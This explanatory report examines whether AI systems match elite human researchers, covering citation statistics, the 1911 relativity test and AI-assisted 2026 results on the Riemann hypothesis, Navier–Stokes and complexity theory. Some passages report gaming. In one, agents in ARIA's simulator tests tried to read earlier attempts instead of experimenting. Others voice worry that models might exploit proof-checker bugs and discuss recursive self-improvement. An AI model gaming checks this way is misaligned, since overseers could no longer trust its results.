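# Can AI match elite human researchers, and what would that mean for the risks of automated research?

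## What it means to match an elite researcher

Automated research is scientific or engineering work that AI systems do with little human direction. By late 2026, AI systems were writing mathematical proofs, running experiments on other AI systems and drafting whole papers. In November 2026, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Scientists disagree about how close such systems come to the best human researchers. The answer matters outside science too, because building AI is also research, and a system that did it as well as the best people could help build its own successor.

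Elite researchers are the small group of scientists whose work changes what a field believes or does, while competent experts do sound work within the field as it stands. The gap between them is hard to measure even in people, partly because research involves several different jobs.

### The stages of research

Research involves choosing a problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments that could distinguish between them, running the experiments, interpreting the results and persuading other scientists. Projects move back and forth between these stages, but each requires a different ability, and a person or team can be much better at some than at others.

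In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths to look for the tiny difference in travel time expected if the Earth moved through the ether, the medium that physicists supposed light to travel in. They found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that although the experiment was superb, many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten by just enough to cancel the signal. In 1905 Albert Einstein's special relativity removed the need for an ether. Einstein and Lorentz differed in interpretation, and persuading other physicists took longer still.

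AI systems can be just as uneven. In a research roundup, the AI company Anthropic (2026) described a February 2026 physics paper in which a model found a simple formula hidden inside a complicated one. Language models are best at spotting structure in long symbolic expressions. But people had identified the problem, and the physics they had uncovered would have been interesting even without the simple formula.

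Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the unevenness comes from how language models are built. *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into deduction (applying a rule to a case to get a result), induction (drawing a rule from many cases and their results) and abduction (inventing an explanation for a surprising result). He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents abduction, so they could work out the consequences of Einstein's axioms but could never have proposed the axioms. He bases this on one historical case, and he wrote in January 2026, before that autumn's proofs. His distinction between deduction and abduction may also be too sharp, since finding the intermediate statement that makes a hard proof work looks a lot like small-scale abduction.

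Unevenness also limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI made 80% of the work on a project instantaneous, the project would run only five times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who write *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. This implies that about 61% of authors (6/π²) publish exactly one paper and only about 6% publish ten or more. The exponent varies somewhat by field.

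Lotka's law counts papers without regard to their quality. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked at citations, mainly in the careers of 2,887 physicists. Once they allowed for how many papers a scientist wrote at each age, the most cited paper was equally likely to be any in the sequence, the first or the last. They explained this with a simple model:

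*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations a paper collects, *Q* is a number specific to the author that stays fixed for a whole career, and *p* is luck, which the model draws separately for each paper. *Q* is easy to estimate. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes averaging the logarithm of citations over all of a scientist's papers, subtracting the average logarithm of luck, and taking the exponential. According to *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, the model accurately predicts a scientist's later citations and even prizes.

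Fame is a noisy sign of skill because luck multiplies ability and reputations tend to rest on one famous paper. Suppose that one physicist has twice the *Q* of another, and that one standard deviation of luck (on a logarithmic scale) multiplies or divides a paper's citations by about 2.7. If each publishes one paper, the weaker physicist's paper gets more citations 31% of the time. If each publishes 25, the weaker physicist still has the most-cited paper about 16% of the time. Averaging over all 25 papers, as the calculation of *Q* does, reduces the chance of ranking them wrongly to below 1%.

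*Q* may not measure talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers a rival explanation in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references they find there. Papers with many citations then gather more, whatever their merit, and an upgraded version of this model could also account for the pattern that *Q* was meant to explain. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the *Q* model, which assumes each person's *Q* is fixed, captures differences between people but not how one person's impact rises and falls over a career. So citations are fairly good at identifying a small group at the top, but much less good at showing who in that group is the most skilled, or why.

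The same arithmetic applies to AI, except that an AI system can make far more attempts than a person. Under the same assumptions about luck, the best of 10,000 papers would typically collect more than six times the citations of the best of 25 by an author with the same *Q*. A single spectacular result from an AI system is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many attempts the system made and who selected that result.

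### Three standards

"As good as a top scientist" can mean at least three things. The lowest standard is to match a competent expert. Most tests use this standard because those are the people testers can recruit and pay by the hour. A higher standard is to match the best person in the world on a given task, as chess programs have long done. The highest is to change a field, so that other scientists work differently or believe something new.

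A system can meet the second standard and miss the third, since somebody else may have set the task. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, makes this distinction in remarks reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, saying that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. A researcher, human or machine, can also meet the third standard and miss the second, since one lucky and important result can change a field even if its author is unreliable at everyday work.

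*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) has a separate scale for whether a laboratory could do without its people, which none of these standards settles. At *adequacy*, AI systems alone make some progress, however slow. At *parity*, removing the AI would hurt progress more than removing the humans. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would speed up progress, as it already would in an effort to win as many chess games as possible per dollar. In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents left alone with AI research would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not have been totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. An AI workforce could pass parity because of its size, even if no single system were as good as the best human.

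### The 1911 test

Hassabis has also proposed a test of the third standard, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it had the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

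General relativity is a good choice because so little data pointed to it. Newton's theory of gravity had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and Zahavy notes that astronomers preferred to attribute it to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system could not have reached general relativity by fitting curves to observations.

The cutoff date matters because a modern model has already read how the science turned out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much this helps by giving a fairly small open model pairs of rival theories and asking which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names left in, but in only 48%, no better than chance, with every name disguised. It still scored 100% on relativity with the names disguised, because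 it could recognise the theory from the algebra alone. The knowledge therefore has to be missing from the training text, since hiding names is not enough.

That is difficult to arrange because later text can leak into the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented a model trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) of English text from before 1931. The filters let some later text through, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to catch such leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The method measures how unexpected each event is, given the model's predictions, and also quizzes the model on the events. A correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked in.

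So far the results are modest. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena fit together.

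These failures reveal little about the best current systems, because a system might fail the 1911 test for lack of training text. Old text is scarce and badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. They estimated that all the historical text they could gather would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

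Success would be impressive but would leave many questions unanswered. Whoever tells the system to work on gravity has already done the first stage of research for it, which is choosing the problem. The training text would also contain part of the discovery, since Einstein had published the key idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in 1907. And one success in theoretical physics would not show that the system could run a laboratory, persuade sceptics or repeat the achievement.

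Simulated worlds with invented laws of nature avoid the problem of leaked history, since no book describes them. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, has built such tests, where AI agents experiment on a hidden simulator and submit the rules they find. Information could still leak when old logs were visible in early runs, and some agents tried to read previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

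### Well-specified and open-ended work

A well-specified task has a goal and a measure of success fixed in advance, so a person or program can check an answer quickly. "Prove this theorem" and "make this program run faster" are both well specified. In open-ended research, the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. "Why do large language models make things up?" is open-ended, and much of the work is turning it into a question one can test. This takes what people call research taste, a sense of which problems and experiments are worth doing, which results to trust and when to give up. Research taste also appears as a term in forecasts of AI progress.

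Current training methods favour well-specified work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring must be fast, take little computing power and be hard to cheat. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, makes this possible in mathematics. If all the attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, the model learns little from it, but developers can supply thousands of other problems of suitable difficulty.

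No such score exists for whether a research problem was worth choosing. Citations are a rough measure, but they take years to accumulate, and if Sinatra and colleagues are right, any one paper's count depends heavily on luck. Developers can ask people or another model to judge research ideas instead, but they would then be training the system to produce whatever the judge rates highly, which may not be good research.

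A good score can also mislead. 张 describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave an AI model orbits from several imaginary solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each solar system, rather than the single law that was Newton's achievement.

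It is unclear how far skill carries over from one kind of work to the other. A long proof involves many small open-ended decisions, such as which approach to try and when to drop it, and a model that gets better at proofs may get better at those decisions too. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, who is not an AI enthusiast, called the disproof real conceptual progress, though he noted that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

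Much of the evidence on AI progress uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Testers have to be able to score the tasks, so the tasks tend to be well specified, and few of the skilled professionals who set the times are elite researchers.

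### From research ability to danger

The fear about automated research depends on four things all being true. First, AI systems must be able to do research at or near the elite level, including the parts that no program can score. Famous mathematical problems, experiments with a fixed score, open-ended papers, tests of judgment and laboratory biology each provide evidence about a different kind of research. Second, this ability must speed up AI research and development (the ideas, experiments, engineering and training that go into better AI) inside real companies, where a shortage of chips or slow human decisions could hold it back. Anthropic's measurements of its own speed-up are evidence on this point. Third, the gains must compound, with AI systems designing and training more capable successors (recursive self-improvement). Researchers use mathematical models to study the conditions under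 which this progress would accelerate or fizzle out. Fourth, the speed must do harm, perhaps because dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has built defences, or because developers have too little time to find out whether a new system is safe. Some companies have written rules that take effect when their models reach a certain level of research ability, but those rules help only if the companies notice in time and then act. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. For example, AI could outdo every living mathematician and still barely speed up AI research if companies lack chips.

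## Famous open problems in mathematics and computer science

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can match elite researchers, because generations of them have failed to solve its famous open problems. Before 2026, AI's successes in mathematics were much smaller. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers using 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. A year later, DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a language model to write short programs, set a record on a puzzle about sets of points with no three in a line. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In both AlphaTensor and FunSearch, a separate program scored every attempt, and the Olympiad's organisers already knew the answers.

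Even leading mathematicians expected the great problems to remain unsolved for much longer. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, predicted that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. The proof came about five weeks after his prediction.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. The errors in that estimate depend on the zeta function:

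ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this sum to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each *s* at which the function equals zero adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the larger the real part of *s*, the faster the ripple grows. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" zeros, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he is right, the ripples are as small as they can be, and the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived from the hypothesis in 1976 limits the error there to about 1.1 million. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis, so a proof of it confirms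 all of those too.

An attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 failed, but it improved a related result. Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical checks and refereed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining several existing lines of work. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thought this was a real new idea but saw no way to prove the hypothesis from it, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's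 AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong. But Alpöge had released 17 million lines of Lean that prove both the original hypothesis and a generalised version, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions and so covers primes in regularly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. There was no paper, and Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable "slop".

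Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude over months of repeated attempts, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) takes this contrast from Quanta Magazine's coverage. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The number of attempts and the cost are unclear.

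It is also hard to say how new the main idea is, because so few people understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that on a first look it seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and the study of symmetry. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, compares five proofs written in Lean, three of them originally found by people, by sorting their files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spread across the most fields (effectively 12) and had the highest share of links between steps that joined two different fields (29%). Zador's sorting was automatic and fairly crude, and a proof that has to build its own tools will naturally touch more fields. Still, Tao had said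 in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and so far a new connection looks closer to what happened.

### Checking 17 million lines

A computer can check a Lean proof that nobody understands, but people still have to make sure the computer is checking the right thing. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any proof that AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day.

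1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

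The fourth question became more pressing during 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of doing the work. Breitner, who wrote one of the two proven checkers, had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and statements behind them.

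### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, the main one is

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid, whose velocity is **u**. The right side adds up the effects of pressure *p*, viscosity ν (internal friction) and any outside force **f**. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the equations one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. One can win the prize by proving that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, or by finding a smooth start and a smooth force that lead to a blow-up.

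The second option is hard because the force **f** must stay smooth while the flow blows up. One could pick any flow that blows up and define **f** as whatever makes the two sides equal, but **f** would then usually blow up as well. For **f** to stay smooth, the other terms must cancel almost exactly even as they become enormous.

The best method for doing this came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation and his work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They built a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each finer than the last. As Tao (2026) explained, the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, while the fine ones hardly affect the coarse ones. By 2023 the pair had used such layers to produce a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations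 without viscosity), but only with a rough force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University set out to make the force smooth, with help from several AI models. Progress was slow for most of a year, but in August 2026 they succeeded for the Euler equations.

OpenAI announced a solution to the full prize problem on 8 September, and its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how it got there. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem, including both possible answers for Navier–Stokes. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that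 Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used another AI tool to share each group's best insights with the rest. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

So people chose the problem and made several important decisions about where to direct effort, but the agents did the mathematics. The agents also had a human method to build on. OpenAI's Euler proof used a quite different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Scientific American reported that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

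Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the agents came to that method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to forced flows, which most people working on the problem had ignored, after hearing about the pair's progress, as Scientific American also reported. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the most valuable hint, which was to study forced flows.

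OpenAI executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Simon Willison, a programmer, calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At those rates, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, several times the value of the prize.

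On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They again made heavy use of AI. Their result is stronger than OpenAI's theorem, which was enough to settle the prize problem but left open whether blow-up requires an outside force. They used a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that a true solution lies close to it. Tao described this as one of the approaches that experts expected to work, so here too the overall strategy came from people.

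### Three results in theoretical computer science

Three more results from the same autumn concern how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. Two of them overturned what many experts believed.

In 3-SAT, a computer receives a list of conditions, such as "*a* is true or *b* is false or *c* is true", and has to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. The best earlier algorithms needed about 1.31ⁿ steps for *n* variables, or roughly 400 billion steps for 100 variables, but each extra variable still multiplied the work by a fixed factor. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm could push that factor arbitrarily close to 1. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that does so. This also disproved a "strong" version of the hypothesis, which had supported many other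 results. For example, researchers had used it to argue that no algorithm could be much faster than the standard one at counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. The new algorithms do not settle P versus NP, the question of whether any algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is a stronger claim than anyone has made for the Riemann or Navier–Stokes proofs. However, 3-SAT is one of the most studied problems in computer science, so the model did not need research taste to see that it mattered. OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days later, with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October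 2026) that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days, so experts could probably grasp the main idea quickly once they had seen it.

A second result, VP ≠ VNP, is about two formulas that look almost the same. For a 2-by-2 grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*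 (November 2026) records that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of this on 23 November, both with Lean versions. Fortnow considered the result the most important in computational complexity of the year so far.

The third result is about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers, or matrices, which takes up much of the computing in modern AI. The school method takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating the trick on ever larger blocks reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest conceivable, since even writing down the answer takes *n*² steps. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, the number of operations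 for *n* = 10,000 is as follows:

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen (1969) | about 2.81 | about 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best before 2026 | about 2.37 | about 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI (2026) | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| What many experts expected | 2 | 10⁸ |

The new exponent saves a factor of only about three over the old record at this size, and less for smaller matrices. Constant factors matter more in practice. They were so large in the earlier record-holding methods that nobody used those methods, and the exponent alone cannot show whether the new method's constant factors are any smaller. Mathematically, the more surprising half of the result is that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI published the faster algorithm in October and that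 outside researchers have since proved for themselves that it works.

In all three cases people had posed the question decades earlier. The costs and the numbers of failed attempts are unclear.

### Comparing AI with elite mathematicians

These results are strong evidence that AI can now prove theorems that no living mathematician could. Yates thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Buckmaster compared the events of September to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) starts from that remark and asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess. The successes span several fields and came from two companies, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. The Riemann proof is the most famous of them, but Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT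 are better evidence of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge, a serious number theorist, spent months on the Riemann proof.

People posed all these problems, which was a large part of the work. A famous open problem is already precisely stated, and generations of mathematicians have judged it worth solving. So none of these results meets Hassabis's demand for original conjectures. The closest is Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, during which it turned to a related question and made progress. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took this as evidence that AI can do interesting research, not only solve the specific problems people give it. But the related question was also well known, and a single case is weak evidence.

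Some critics also say that the ideas came from people. That is largely true of Navier–Stokes, but the objection is weak in general because human mathematicians build on earlier work too. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers made this point about OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May. He wrote that the model had used some difficult human mathematics, but that nobody credits, or should credit, any human with the solution itself.

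Unreported failures are a more serious problem for judging how reliable these systems are than for judging what AI can do at its best. Companies rarely publish how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve, but OpenAI named the targets of its September effort. Its agents tried all six Millennium problems that were then open and solved one, although OpenAI moved agents away from the other five before they had had much time. Human mathematicians had been failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and mostly did not publish their failures either. A proof is no less correct for having taken ten million attempts, as long as there is an easy way to recognise the attempt that works.

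Mathematical proofs can be checked by machine, but few other sciences have an equivalent way to check results. Alessandro Masullo's human-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis shows how much this matters. Torres recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft on the same day that Alpöge's proof was posted. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but readers with AI models reported problems within about eight hours. By then, several independent checkers had accepted the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof.

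This makes it risky to assume that AI will be as good at biology, or at AI research itself, as it is at mathematics. But fast, reliable checking may be less of an advantage than it seems. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before translating it into Lean, so for most of those 88 hours they had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising. Checking probably helped more in training, where it let developers reward correct proofs.

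The computer science results arguably did more than the Riemann proof to change what a field believes, which is the third standard for elite research. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had built their own work on it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis undermined a whole body of research, and the exponent of 9/4 contradicted what many specialists expected.

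### Learning from the proofs

A proof usually explains why a theorem is true, as well as showing that it is. If mathematicians cannot read a proof, they may learn little beyond the fact that the theorem is true. Zador reports that many mathematicians call proofs like the Riemann one "sterile" for this reason. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

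Some of the criticism is about the companies' habits more than about AI. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this in October, when by her count it spread 372 results over 719 files, with poor credit to earlier work and some errors serious enough for a retraction. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying written proof. The theorem is still true, but the Lean check does not show that the written argument is correct.

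In early September, before either Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that the problem had little direct practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already knew how well their simulations worked. He argued that it was valuable mainly because solving it could lead to further advances, and warned that an AI-generated solution might answer the question but spoil it as a source of those advances.

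So far, people have understood some of the results much faster than others. The 3-SAT algorithm had simpler proofs within days. By 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof, written with heavy AI assistance, that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Work in their field had continued, which is mild evidence against what Tao feared. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof was harder to understand. Tao could see its general strategy but thought it needed more work to become a proper paper.

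The Riemann proof was the hardest of all to read. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but this would have removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them well-established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a second edition, of about 300,000 lines, includes explanations for human readers. Jay estimates that the compact edition is equivalent to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which would still be very long for a proof but short enough for a group of specialists to read.

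Rubinstein has made the most detailed attempt to explain the argument in classical terms. The 22 November draft of his guide, written with three AI systems, runs to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and then reduces that inequality to thirteen smaller statements, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Aaronson expects that it will take years to distil the ideas. Before the Riemann proof, Avigad (2026) found in *The Future of Mathematics* that the profession's response to AI was mostly positive, even though mathematicians accepted that their daily work would change.

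## AI research experiments with a fixed score

A program can also score many experiments on AI systems, though a high score proves much less than a checked proof does. Researchers pick a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small language model, and AI agents change the code and measure the effect on that number. In 2026 agents beat people on several tests of this kind. How much those wins mean depends on who the people were, how long they worked and what the score didn't measure.

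### A weak teacher and a strong student

People train today's AI models partly by marking answers as good or bad. If future models are more knowledgeable than the people marking their answers, some of the marks will be wrong, and the models may learn to repeat the mistakes. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by training a strong model on examples marked by a weaker one. They hope the strong model, which has already learned a lot, will pick up the task from the marks without copying the errors.

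Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on this problem, and Anthropic published the results in April 2026. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student about four billion. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered:

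performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. A method scores 0 if it leaves the student no better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher picks correctly 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's marks recovers (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap.

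Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel. Each could propose ideas, write code, train models and analyse the results in any order. It could also submit its student's answers for scoring as often as it wanted to a separate server, where the correct answers stayed. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could copy each other's code. With no starting directions, they converged on a few popular approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They progressed faster and reached a higher score when the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they ran full experiments before checking whether an idea's premise held.

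The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two of the paper's authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. In the invented example, those scores would mean accuracies of about 79% and 65%.

The agents worked far more hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The two sides were closer in cost. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, so $18,000 would buy 120 hours of human work, before any computing costs.

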